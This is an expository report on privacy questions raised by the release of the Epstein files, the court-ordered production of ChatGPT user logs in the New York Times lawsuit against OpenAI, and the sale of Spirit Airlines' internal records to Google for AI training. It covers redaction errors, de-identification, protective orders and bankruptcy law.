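The Epstein files are records from US investigations of Jeffrey Epstein and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell. Epstein, a financier, died in jail in 2019 while facing federal sex-trafficking charges. The files include emails, financial records, photographs and statements by people he abused. A survivor can therefore be the author of one record and also appear in many records made by other people.

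Congress ordered the release of the Epstein files, whereas RockYou's passwords became public through a crime. By the time the files came out, AI tools could already process millions of pages. The Enron emails took about a year to become a research corpus, but journalists were questioning an AI system about the Epstein files within two days of the largest release.

### What the law required

A House committee published some records before Congress passed the law. In September 2025 it released more than 33,000 pages that it had subpoenaed from the Justice Department, including FBI files and victims' statements, according to the Washington Examiner's *House releases 33,000 pages of Epstein files from DOJ*. Much of this was already public. On 12 November the committee released thousands of documents from Epstein's estate. Many were emails he had sent to reporters and to rich or influential friends,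 according to WHYY's *Takeaways from the newly released Epstein files*.

President Trump signed Congress' *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2025) a week later. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to publish the department's unclassified records on Epstein and Maxwell, including flight logs, plea deals and internal messages about whether to charge anyone. The department may not withhold anything because of "embarrassment, reputational harm, or political sensitivity". It may withhold or redact the parts of a record that:

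- identify victims, or come from personal or medical files whose release would clearly be an unwarranted invasion of privacy
- depict child sexual abuse
- would jeopardise an active investigation or prosecution
- show death, physical abuse or injury
- contain properly classified information

The Act permits the department to hide victims' details but does not require it to, so their privacy depended on the department's own rules, other laws and a court order that covered some of the records. The Act does not give victims a chance to check a record before publication, and it sets no limits on what readers may do with the files. It also requires a "searchable and downloadable format", which is as convenient for someone building a dataset as for a journalist.

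### Three million pages in ten weeks

The department missed its 19 December deadline. By late December it had released thousands of heavily redacted pages and photos, mostly in two batches, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Working ‘Around the Clock’ to Review Remaining Epstein Files* (2025). The Washington Times (2026) put the total released by early January at 12,285 documents, or 125,575 pages, with about two million files still under review.

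On 30 January 2026 the department published more than three million pages, 2,000 videos and 180,000 images. In a letter to Congress, the Justice Department (2026) said this brought the total to nearly 3.5 million pages, out of more than six million it had collected. It attributed much of the difference to duplicates and irrelevant material. It had also redacted or withheld about 200,000 pages under legal privileges, such as attorney-client privilege, although the Act does not list privilege as a reason for withholding.

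More than 500 lawyers and other staff did the first review, and 40 specialised lawyers then checked samples of their work. A senior official told the reviewers to get through 1,000 pages a day each, as CNN's Polantz reported in *DOJ pleads with lawyers to get through ‘grind’ of Epstein files*. In an eight-hour day, that is less than half a minute per page.

According to the Justice Department's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), the review software highlighted the names on a confidential list of victims. The department warned reviewers that the highlighting could miss misspelled names and did not work on images or Excel files. Reviewers also had to notice indirect clues that a list of names does little to catch, such as a victim's school, job or relatives.

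In November 2026, a sworn declaration in a lawsuit over the redactions identified the platform as Everlaw, according to Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026). Everlaw offers generative AI tools, but it is unclear whether the reviewers used them. The Justice Department's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the DOJ Everlaw Platform* (2026) describes an AI assistant that can pick out text, faces and locations in uploaded records. The department also says there that it need not individually notify everyone whose personal information is in the records. The documented weaknesses in the redaction process are a simple name search and very little time per page, and the use of Everlaw is not evidence that AI caused the failures.

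### Exposed names and withdrawn files

Some victims' names appeared in full. Michigan Public (2026) reported that others were easy to identify because their first name was visible in one document and their last name in another. In early February, the Justice Department told federal judges in New York that it had taken down thousands of files because of such errors, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ takes down thousands of Epstein docs*.

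The number of people exposed is in dispute. In a class action filed in March 2026, survivors put it at about 100, according to CP24's *Epstein survivors sue Justice Department and Google over release of private information* (2026). Their lawyers had earlier pointed to thousands of redaction errors and asked the Justice Department to take down millions of documents. A report in To Vima mentions dozens of victims and quotes officials as saying that the errors were limited and that they fixed them when notified. A single page can expose someone, even though a few thousand faulty files may be a small share of such a large release.

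The department also redacted material it should have published. It admitted redacting one of Epstein's own email addresses by mistake, according to Ms. Magazine's *Todd Blanche Confirmed as Attorney General* (2026). Its protocol required reviewers to leave those addresses visible. ABC News' *Lawmakers who reviewed unredacted Epstein files blast DOJ over blacked-out names* (2026) reported that Republican and Democratic lawmakers who saw unredacted files complained of other passages wrongly blacked out. Redacting more across the board would therefore not have solved the problem.

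The department's inspector general is auditing the redactions and the handling of survivors' complaints, according to AP's *Justice Department’s watchdog is reviewing compliance with the law* (2026).

### Searching the files

People began using AI on the files before Congress passed the Act. The House committee had posted its September release as images in no discernible order. A Reddit user had a language model transcribe and summarise them for a searchable database, according to 404 Media's *Data hoarder uses AI to create searchable database of Epstein files*.

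The best-documented tool belongs to The New York Times. Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2026), in *Epstein Files Engine*, describe how it works:

1. A reporter asks a question in ordinary English, such as what the files contain about a particular person.
2. A language model turns the question into database queries.
3. The database searches the files, the newspaper's archive and a feed of other outlets' headlines.
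4. The model writes a report on what is new, with citations to the documents.
5. The reporter checks those documents and does further reporting.

A prototype answered its first question on 1 February, two days after the main release. By mid-June more than 100 journalists had asked 4,500 questions, and the results had contributed to at least 20 articles. The newspaper told reporters to treat every answer as fallible. Many leads concerned living people and unproven allegations, and most failed fact-checking.

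This use involves searching the files rather than training on them, so the files do not affect the model's parameters. Search can still threaten privacy because it makes one mention among three million pages easy to find. In one case the system tried to identify the author of an anonymous document by comparing its style with other writing in the files, which blacking out names does not prevent.

Researchers have also analysed Epstein's emails without training a model on them. *Layered Ego Networks in Email Communication* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) compares them with Enron's to see whether people's contacts form circles of closer and more distant relationships. The researchers studied who wrote to whom and how often, not what the messages said. The department had released the emails mostly as redacted PDF files, which are hard to analyse, so they used a structured copy from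 Jmail, an independent site. It contained about 1.15 million emails before filtering. Researchers now usually use Jmail's copy for such work, so a correction by the department may not reach them unless Jmail makes it too.

### Training on the files

At least one developer, sleeping-ai, has trained a model on Epstein's emails. *Epstein-LLM*, on Hugging Face, is OpenAI's GPT-2 fine-tuned on Epstein's and Enron's emails for what the developer calls a "creative writing investigation". The model has about 0.1 billion parameters and had 47 downloads in a month. In a short description, the developer names the two email datasets but doesn't mention redaction or consent.

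Anyone can train such a model because the text is available in a convenient form. *Epstein Files 20K Dataset* catalogues a dataset made from the November 2025 House release, along with others derived from it. The main dataset is a single table on Hugging Face, with the text of each document in one column and its file name in the other. That is enough for fine-tuning or building a question-answering tool, but its existence doesn't establish that anyone has used it for either.

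There is no public record of a major AI company deliberately training on the files, and no known published benchmark is built on them. Developers who collect training text from the web may have included some of the files anyway, but outsiders often can't check, as with Enron's emails.

### After a correction

Software can copy and index a new web page within hours. A correction takes longer because someone has to notice the error, report it and wait for the department to act. The department set up an email inbox for victims on the day of the main release. It had already promised to redact a victim's details on request, even if they were in public court records, according to ABC News (2026). But these measures apply only to the department's own website, and they require victims to search a collection about their abuse for their own details.

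Bloomberg Law's *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data* reports that, according to survivors' lawyers, the withdrawn documents are still available on other sites and the department has done nothing to demand their removal. Survivors are also suing Google, which they accuse of indexing and storing the exposed files. The complaint alleges that Google's AI Mode, which writes answers to search queries, displayed survivors' full names and contact information when people searched for their names (Claims Journal, 2026). Google did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

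The effect of a later redaction depends on where the copied information is:

| Copy | Effect of correcting the department's file | What someone else has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | None on copies already downloaded | Each holder replaces or deletes the page |
| AI-written summary or image caption | None | The holder finds it and deletes or rewrites it |
| Search index | The old text disappears once the search engine updates its copy | The search engine removes copies from other sites too |
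| Trained model | None | The developer retrains the model without the page, or blocks certain outputs |

Search is the easiest of these to fix. If Google's AI Mode took survivors' details from indexed pages, removing every such page should stop it from showing those details. But a model that had memorised the details could still produce them.

Finding every copy of a page is difficult even within one collection. The department acknowledged that the release contains duplicates and reviewers probably redacted some inconsistently. Nguyen and colleagues built a tool that could help, although they designed it to show reporters which pages were new. It scores the similarity of two pages as (*t* + *v* + 1)/3, where *t* measures how closely their text matches and *v* how closely they look alike. Each is 1 for a perfect match, and the tool flags pairs that score at least 0.92 as duplicates. From a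 sample of 400 pairs, the researchers estimated that it catches 86% of true duplicates, but only 28% of the pairs it flags are duplicates. Someone using it to correct a dataset would have to check many false matches and would still miss some duplicates.

The department could make corrections easier by confidentially sending the identification numbers of withdrawn files to the main sites that host copies. That would not correct copies people have downloaded privately. Publishing the numbers would carry the same risk as publishing Larson and Leach's list of personal details in the tobacco files. Blocking a model from producing victims' names raises a similar problem, because the developer would need a list of the names.

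### Disclosure without exposure

The public has a strong claim to most of these records because they concern how prosecutors treated a wealthy offender and which powerful people kept dealing with him. The Times used its search tool to produce articles on politics, finance and universities, and readers could follow them without knowing who the victims were.

Many survivors also wanted the records released. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, described the vote in Congress as the result of years of effort by survivors. But asking the government to disclose what Epstein and his associates did is different from agreeing to have one's own name and address published. Survivors who campaigned for the Act also could not consent for those who had never come forward. A Marist poll found that more than three-quarters of Americans supported releasing the files with victims' names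 redacted, according to JURIST's *Trump signs Epstein Files Transparency Act into law*.

The main conflict was over how quickly to release the records. Congress set a short deadline after the government had kept them closed for years, and a longer one would have given officials more opportunity to protect themselves or their allies. But the department could have staggered the release by publishing internal messages about charging decisions first and letting victims' lawyers check the sensitive files before they were released. It had already identified especially sensitive categories, such as victims' earlier statements, for extra checks in New York. A judge could have supervised the order of release to prevent the department from using victims' privacy as an excuse to delay embarrassing records.

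The same purpose can help to judge the AI tools. A search system is close to what survivors campaigned for if journalists use it to investigate Epstein's associates and check its answers. A creative writing model trained on the emails adds nothing to accountability, so the public's claim to the information does not justify it.

Hawkins (2026) reports in *Survivors of Epstein’s Abuse Say They Feel Snubbed by the DOJ* that by September 2026 survivors were losing hope that the Attorney General would investigate Epstein's network. Some had lost their privacy without getting the investigation they wanted. Massie's House bill, *Epstein Files Transparency Act II*, would let victims and state attorneys general sue to enforce the original Act. Because that Act places duties only on the Justice Department, such a suit probably could not make anyone else delete copies of the files.

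## ChatGPT conversations as evidence in the New York Times lawsuit

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build the models behind ChatGPT. The newspaper's lawyers wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeats those articles, and the best evidence is its past answers to users. A federal court in New York has ordered OpenAI to hand over 108 million conversations. Unlike the Epstein files, which anyone can read, these conversations go only to people working on the case. The users are not parties to the lawsuit, and nobody asked their permission.

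The suit is one of 16 that the court handles together, according to the National Law Review (2026). The other plaintiffs include several news publishers and a group of authors. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rules on disputes over evidence, and either side can challenge her rulings before District Judge Sidney Stein.

### What the logs could prove

Extraction tests like those on the Enron emails show whether a model can repeat a passage, but the tester chooses the prompts. Conversation logs show what ordinary users typed and how ChatGPT responded. In January 2024 OpenAI called the repetition of news articles "a rare bug", and the publishers suing it later quoted that phrase against it (News Plaintiffs, 2026). With a large enough sample of logs, the publishers could measure how often ChatGPT repeats articles.

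The logs also matter to fair use, OpenAI's main defence. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The publishers want to show that people use ChatGPT instead of reading the news, while OpenAI wants to show that most people use it for other things. If OpenAI relies on conversations unrelated to news, the publishers have a good argument for seeing them too.

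### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting logs. Wang refused to make OpenAI keep them all, but asked whether the company could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them. By May she still had no clear answer. In an order dated 13 May, Wang (2025) told OpenAI to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user requested its deletion or a privacy law required it. She did not require OpenAI to notify the users.

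OpenAI (2025) replied the next day that the order would make it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. When she refused to reconsider, Wang (2025) gave the example of a user who gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. If many users did this, the remaining logs would understate the copying. Stein upheld the order in June and said it was a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats for this reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

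The inference is plausible, but most people presumably delete chats for other reasons, such as having asked about an illness. Wang encouraged the parties to propose a way to check whether deleted chats differed from the rest.

Belanger (2025) reported in *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users* that two users tried to intervene. The first filed on behalf of his company, and Wang rejected his request because the company needed a lawyer to file for it. The second argued that the order created a mass surveillance programme. Wang replied that telling a private company to keep records for a lawsuit does not create one.

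Users who hire a lawyer must also show that the existing parties do not adequately represent their interest before they can intervene as of right in a federal lawsuit. This was harder to show because OpenAI was already arguing for its users' privacy. But OpenAI also wanted to keep damaging evidence from its opponents, and it could have dropped the privacy argument at any time in exchange for something else it wanted.

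Wang said at a hearing in May that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). OpenAI's general duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. The publishers kept access to the chats already saved, and OpenAI continued to save deleted chats from some accounts linked to web domains the publishers had flagged, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI no longer forced to save deleted chats*.

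### Choosing twenty million conversations

OpenAI stores old conversations in compressed files and said it could not search them without decompressing them. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample but disagreed on its size. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

Sample size matters because relevant conversations are rare. The publishers and their expert estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would contain relevant material. If *p* is that share and *n* is the number of conversations in a random sample, the sample should contain about *n* × *p* relevant ones. At the 95% confidence level, the margin of error is roughly 1.96/√(*n* × *p*) as a fraction of the estimate of *p*.

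| Sample | Expected relevant conversations | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 200 to 1,200 | 14% to 6% |
| 120 million | 1,200 to 7,200 | 6% to 2% |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 to 84,000 | 2% to 1% |

Twenty million conversations are enough for a reasonable overall estimate, though probably not for comparing one newspaper with another. OpenAI described the sample as random and drawn from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample excludes business and education accounts, and the chats OpenAI saved under the 2025 preservation order are too recent to be in it.

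OpenAI began removing identifying details in August. In October the publishers demanded the whole sample, saying that OpenAI had agreed to provide it. OpenAI said it had agreed only to search the sample for relevant conversations.

In an order dated 7 November, Wang (2025) sided with the publishers. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why it was inadequate to remove identifying details and rely on the case's existing protective order, which limits the use of evidence. She also cited a case in which music publishers received five million records from the AI company Anthropic. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had offered to hand over those records. On 3 December Wang refused to reconsider, and the next day she extended the order to the authors.

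### Privacy against proof

In its main brief to Stein, OpenAI (2025) called the order one of the largest transfers of private personal information a US district court had ever required. It argued that at least 99.99% of the conversations had no specific relevance to the publishers' claims, and that the users who wrote them had no chance to object. Its de-identification process removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but was not designed to remove medical details, finances or trade secrets. Even a record without a name can identify someone. After AOL released the search queries of 650,000 anonymised users in 2006, two Times reporters identified one of them.

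OpenAI proposed handing over only conversations that matched search terms or shared strings of words with the publishers' works. It would use classifier programs to sort the rest by topic without anyone reading them. In an earlier letter, OpenAI (2025) argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order.

The publishers' reply brief is sealed, as *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* notes, so some of their arguments are known only from the rulings and OpenAI's responses. They argued that de-identification and the protective order dealt with the privacy risk. They also objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy. In response to OpenAI's figures, they cited research that classified 14% to 24% of ChatGPT conversations as seeking information. OpenAI pointed out that this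 category includes questions about health or the number of stars in the Milky Way.

OpenAI's proposal looks adequate for finding word-for-word copying, but it could miss summaries that save someone from reading an article, since these may share few exact phrases with it. According to Ars Technica, the publishers were also looking for false claims that ChatGPT attributed to them, which might not match any article. If OpenAI ran the classifiers, the publishers would also have to trust their opponent's account of the conversations they didn't see. As a compromise, the publishers' experts could have run their own searches on the full sample in a secure setting, with people reading only the matches and a small random selection of the rest.

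OpenAI also accused the court of a double standard. The Times had refused to hand over about 82,000 conversations from ChatExplorer, its own AI tool, partly to protect its reporters' work, and Wang had sided with the Times. She found the logs neither relevant nor proportional to the needs of the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025), which is a separate question from whether they were private. Still, the Times's objection suggests that it knows how revealing such logs can be.

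### Judge Stein's ruling

Stein upheld the production orders on 5 January 2026. He had to decide only whether Wang had clearly erred or misapplied the law. He accepted her view that three safeguards protected users. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists them as the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification and the protective order. He also agreed that conversations without any copied text could be relevant to fair use.

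OpenAI's best precedent was *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 decision in an insider trading case, in which an appeals court rejected an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped calls without first limiting them to relevant ones. Stein found that case different because ChatGPT users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026). He also found that OpenAI had cited no case requiring Wang to choose the least intrusive method or explain why she rejected it, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

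The distinction explains why users have a weaker complaint about how OpenAI got their words. It is less persuasive about the later use of those words as evidence, because people also choose to send email through Google without expecting a newspaper's lawyers to read it.

### Another 88 million, and a motion for sanctions

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, and to agree with the plaintiffs on how to de-identify them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes the order. These logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). So they are better evidence of what the model would do without the filter. But two months earlier, Stein had counted the limit of 20 million logs as a protection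 for users.

*OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the parties were to discuss the privacy safeguards for these logs in a confidential settlement conference. Users could not attend or find out what the lawyers proposed on their behalf.

In July the News Plaintiffs asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They accused it of hiding its ability to search its logs, deleting or compressing billions of conversations, and replacing millions of conversations they had selected for the sample. They also alleged that OpenAI had redacted the 20 million conversations so heavily that they were "unusable". They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs would have shown substantial copying. OpenAI rejected the accusations and cited the protection of its users, according to 24matins' *La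 guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026).

If the allegation about redaction is true, de-identification damaged the evidence as well as protecting users. News articles are full of names, so a program that removes names from ChatGPT's answers could remove parts of a copied article and make the copying harder to detect. But leaving in every name that might come from a news story would expose some users and the people they wrote about.

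By November 2026, both sides were waiting for the court to rule on whether to decide fair use without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### What a protective order restricts

Protective orders commonly have four parts:

- The recipients may use the material only for the lawsuit.
- Only certain people may see the most sensitive material, usually the outside lawyers, their experts and the court.
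- Anyone who wants to include it in a court filing must redact it or ask to file it under seal.
- When the case ends, the recipients must return or destroy it, though lawyers can often keep their own notes and copies of filings.

Under terms like these, the Times could not give the logs to a reporter or train a model on them, and a judge could punish violations. FERC and Congress placed no such limits on people who downloaded the Enron emails or the Epstein files.

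The News Plaintiffs also describe their lawyers and experts reviewing training data and ChatGPT output in a "sandbox", a tightly controlled environment. OpenAI originally proposed the sandbox for the training data, as a single room in San Francisco with laptops it would supply. The arrangement is inconvenient for the lawyers but makes stray copies much less likely.

A protective order still lets the other side read the conversations. The appeals court made this point in *Rajaratnam* when it found such an order insufficient to protect the callers. Users have no practical way to check who has read their chats or whether the recipients have destroyed their copies.

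Material filed in court can become public, because the public generally has a right to see documents that judges rely on, and a judge needs a good reason to keep them sealed. In September 2026, newly unsealed messages from OpenAI and Microsoft entered the court record. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that in one of them, the head of ChatGPT wrote that AI products posed an "existential threat" to publishers. Like the tobacco companies' memos, such messages show how a company understood the effects of its business. A user's conversation rarely has that kind of public value, but one in which ChatGPT copied an article could easily become an exhibit. The lawyers could usually quote only the copied text.

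### What users had agreed to

OpenAI's consumer terms allow it to use conversations to provide and improve its services, including by training models unless the user opts out. Its privacy policy says it may disclose personal data when the law requires it. OpenAI normally deletes a chat within 30 days of a user's request, unless it is legally required to keep it. A user who accepted these terms and policies had some warning that a court might obtain their conversations.

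That is weak evidence that these users consented to the disclosure in this case. They agreed to send text to OpenAI in return for an answer. The clause about legal obligations states that OpenAI will obey a court, but not that a newspaper's experts may read a conversation about a user's immigration status to study how people use ChatGPT. Few users would have expected this even if they had read the policy, and users could refuse the clause only by not using the service.

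The orders did not depend on users' consent. A court can compel a company to produce records that it promised to keep secret, so the publishers would have had much the same claim to the logs if OpenAI's policy had said nothing about lawsuits. Users' agreement to the service is a better defence for OpenAI against their complaints than for the publishers' reading of their chats. If the disclosure is justified, it is justified by the need for evidence and the limits on its use.

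People who deleted their chats have a stronger objection, because they had tried to withdraw them. The preservation order overrode that choice for everyone, although the reason for the order applied only to users who might have deleted chats to hide copied articles.

OpenAI's terms do not cover third parties. If the analyst in the opening example had asked ChatGPT to draft her apology to her colleague, the log might mention the man in hospital. De-identification would probably remove his name but not the mention of his operation. He never agreed to the terms and could not have deleted the chat.

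## Spirit Airlines: staff messages sold to Google in bankruptcy

Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, stopped flying on 2 May 2026 and then auctioned its internal records, which Google agreed to buy for $10 million. The records include about 100 million emails, almost 200 times as many as Carnegie Mellon's version of the Enron emails. Google wants to use the records to train AI models, whereas lawyers in the ChatGPT lawsuit may use people's conversations only as evidence.

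### From the shutdown to the judge's approval

Spirit filed for bankruptcy in August 2025, and a steep rise in jet fuel prices put it out of business the following spring. About 17,000 people lost their jobs, according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*. The company's main task was then to sell its assets and pay its creditors. On 14 August 2026, Google won a virtual auction for Spirit's data. Mercor, a startup that supplies labelled data to AI developers, became the backup buyer at $7.5 million.

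Spirit filed notice of the result at 10 p.m. that day, and objections were due by 4 p.m. on Monday, according to PPC Land (2026). The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA had found the plan in the bankruptcy filings, where its parent union, CWA, said it was "buried". Gizmodo's *Former Spirit Employees Aren’t Happy About Its AI Deal With Google* reports that the flight attendants' union objected on the Tuesday. That was apparently a day late, but the court still postponed its hearing to September, and later to October. Meanwhile, another data startup, Micro1, tried to outbid Google, SiliconANGLE reported.

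The union's president, Sara Nelson, said in a statement on CWA's website (2026), "We did not and do not consent." Hong (2026) reports in *‘Adding insult to injury’* that in its court filing, the union asked for flight attendants' information to be left out, but did not seek to undo the auction or stop Spirit from making money from its data.

In October, a consumer privacy ombudsman appointed to advise the court credited Spirit and Google with "consequential steps" to protect customers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*. Members of Congress were more worried about the staff, and on 8 October Representative Steven Horsford and Senator Elizabeth Warren led 119 colleagues in a letter to the heads of both companies, according to the Office of Congressman Steven Horsford's *Spirit Airlines to Sell Employee Data to Train Google AI* (2026).

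Google accepted stricter terms in a revised agreement filed on 9 November. Smalley's *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (2026) reports that the flight attendants' union withdrew its objection that day. But according to Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*, the union gave formal notice on 17 November, to take effect only if the court's order substantially matched the new terms. Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google* reports that other unions also dropped their objections.

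Judge Sean Lane approved the sale from the bench on 17 November. He found that the procedures for de-identifying the data complied with data protection law. The next day, EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026) reported that the revised written order was still outstanding and that nobody had confirmed that the transfer was complete.

### What Google bought

PPC Land gives detailed figures from the schedule attached to the August agreement. *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data* (Vasile, 2026) reports that the parties excluded personnel records in November, but that Google still gets most of what it originally sought.

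| Records | August schedule | November terms |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 100 million messages from 80,000 accounts, since 2018 | Mostly included |
| Microsoft Teams | 500 million records | Mostly included |
| Staff files on OneDrive and SharePoint | 37.7 million items | Mostly included |
| Software | 516 code repositories with about 30 million lines of code | Included |
| Bookings | 190 million records, since 2008 | Revenue data included, personal data excluded |
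| Operations | 763,391 flights and 5 million crew assignments | Included |
| Personnel | 175,658 employee records, 3.4 million payroll records, 148,018 tax forms | Excluded, along with medical files, drug and alcohol tests, performance reviews and grievances |
| Customer profiles, call recordings and customer service chats | Excluded | Excluded |

The email and Teams totals are round figures for what Spirit held before anyone removed anything. Google should receive fewer, although Smalley repeated the same totals after the judge's approval. PPC Land calls the 500 million Teams entries records, *Google’s Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question* (Willing, 2026) calls them items, and most news reports call them messages. If they include calendar entries or shared files, for example, people wrote fewer than 500 million messages.

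The sale affected passengers too. Airline booking records normally contain names and itineraries, so the privacy of passengers in those records depends on de-identification. Spirit also kept the right to sell its customer list, including each traveller's yearly spending, separately to hotel and travel companies.

The personnel exclusions have a similar gap. Leaving out a payroll database is easy, but finding every message that mentions a colleague's pay or illness is much harder. At the pace of FERC's Enron reviewers, a thousand people would need about a year to read 100 million emails, so software will have to do most of the review. But the detectors that Larson's team tried on the tobacco files missed whole categories of personal detail.

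### What de-identification was worth

Google opened the bidding at $5 million. According to The Next Web, Mercor countered with $5.2 million, or $7 million if it could take the raw data and remove the identifying details itself. It later raised that conditional offer to $10 million, Willing reports. Google won by also bidding $10 million and leaving the removal of identifying details to an outside contractor.

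Mercor's backup bid, which also relied on an outside contractor, was $7.5 million, so Mercor was willing to pay a third more to handle the records before de-identification. It may have wanted control over the quality of the result, or thought a contractor would remove too much. Dylan Friesner, an investment banker for Spirit, told the court that an acceptable de-identification process could decide the auction.

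### How the process works

The August agreement and the November changes together set out roughly this procedure:

1. Spirit sends the records to a contractor, called the de-identification agent. Under the August terms, Google could choose the agent, and it had to pay for the work.
2. The agent removes or changes details that could tie a record to a person, while preserving the links between records.
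3. The agent assesses the risk that someone could still identify passengers or employees.
4. An independent reviewer, chosen in collaboration with the flight attendants' union, examines that assessment.
5. The agent certifies the data. In August the required standard was the one in California's consumer privacy act, plus a federal standard for health information. Vasile reports that the final standard is higher than the one Spirit had planned.
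6. Google receives the data and must keep it confidential. It may not knowingly identify anyone or try to, and an independent monitor oversees how it handles the data.

The independent reviewer fixes the most obvious weakness in the August terms, which would have let Google choose and pay the agent, comment on its methods and decide whether its certification was satisfactory. The Next Web calls that arrangement standard commercial drafting, but not an independent audit.

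Smalley describes a review of the de-identified data, whereas Airways describes a review of the agent's risk assessment. A reviewer who reads only the assessment could miss names that the agent's software missed.

The ban on identifying people covers only what Google does "intentionally or knowingly", so it may not apply if a model accidentally reproduces a revealing message, as models trained on the Enron emails have reproduced contact details. It also may not bind people who use the resulting model, since they have not signed the agreement.

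The August agreement let Google pass the data to others if they accepted the same restrictions. PPC Land found no cap on the number of transfers and no duty to disclose who received the data. The November duty of confidentiality may narrow this permission, but how far is unclear from published accounts of the terms. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy company, told Smalley that each time someone copies, licenses or steals such a dataset, there is another chance to connect the data points.

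The privacy lawyer Alan Chapell pointed out that Google itself has resisted orders to share search data with competitors by arguing that the data is nearly impossible to anonymise. Google had a commercial reason to argue this, and search queries are different from office email. But according to PPC Land, the European Commission found that Google's first proposal for anonymising the search data removed 90% to 100% of unique queries. Removing unusual content that thoroughly from Spirit's emails would leave little worth paying for.

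### Why the links matter

The August agreement required the agent to preserve "referential integrity", meaning that records which referred to the same person or event before de-identification must still do so afterwards. The invented example below replaces each name with a code that stays the same across Spirit's systems.

| Source | Original record | After de-identification |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | Maria Keller asks Tom Reyes to take her off Thursday's 6 a.m. flight because her father is having heart surgery | Person 4417 asks Person 0932 to take her off Thursday's 6 a.m. flight because her father is having heart surgery |
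| Crew schedule | Reyes replaces Keller with Ana Lund | Person 0932 replaces Person 4417 with Person 6120 |
| IT ticket | Keller reports that her app still shows the flight | Person 4417 reports that her app still shows the flight |
| Flight record | The flight leaves on time with a full crew | No change |
| Email | A manager complains that Keller keeps asking for changes | Person 2085 complains that Person 4417 keeps asking for changes |

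A developer could turn this into a task in a training environment. An agent would receive the Teams message and have to find a replacement, update the schedule and fix the app. A program could then check whether the flight had a full crew. If each system used different codes, the agent could not tell which crew member to replace, and the program could not connect the request with its result. Text from the web rarely contains such a chain of requests, actions and outcomes.

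The same links could expose Keller. A former colleague may remember that she missed the Thursday flight, and the schedule shows only one person dropped out. The colleague then knows Person 4417 is Keller and can read everything else under that code, including the manager's complaint. The message about her father's surgery is in the data too, although he never worked for Spirit and may never have flown with it.

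An agent could reduce this risk by deleting the reason for Keller's request or shifting all dates by the same number of days. Neither change would spoil the scheduling task. But the agent would have to identify the revealing details, which differ from message to message.

### A bankruptcy law written for customers

The US Bankruptcy Code's special rules for selling personal data protect customers rather than staff. The Code defines personally identifiable information as the names, home addresses, email addresses, home phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card numbers that people give a company when they obtain a product or service mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If a record contains one of these, the definition also covers birth dates and anything else that would let someone identify or contact the person.

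Keller's home address therefore counts if she gave it to Spirit when booking a family holiday, but not if she gave it to the personnel department.

The rules apply when a company has told its customers that it will not transfer such information to outsiders, and that policy was in force when the company filed for bankruptcy. The company may then sell the information if the sale is consistent with the policy. Otherwise it needs a court's approval, which can come only after an ombudsman has been appointed and a hearing held. The court must consider the circumstances of the sale and find that nobody has shown it would break other laws. A promise to employees doesn't trigger these rules, because the policy has to concern a product or service that the company offers.

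The ombudsman only advises the court. The Code suggests that the advice cover the company's privacy policy, the likely effects on consumers, and alternatives that would reduce the harm to them. These alternatives can include asking people for consent first. *Chrome Holding Co*, a ruling in the bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, discusses opt-in consent among the ombudsman's recommendations.

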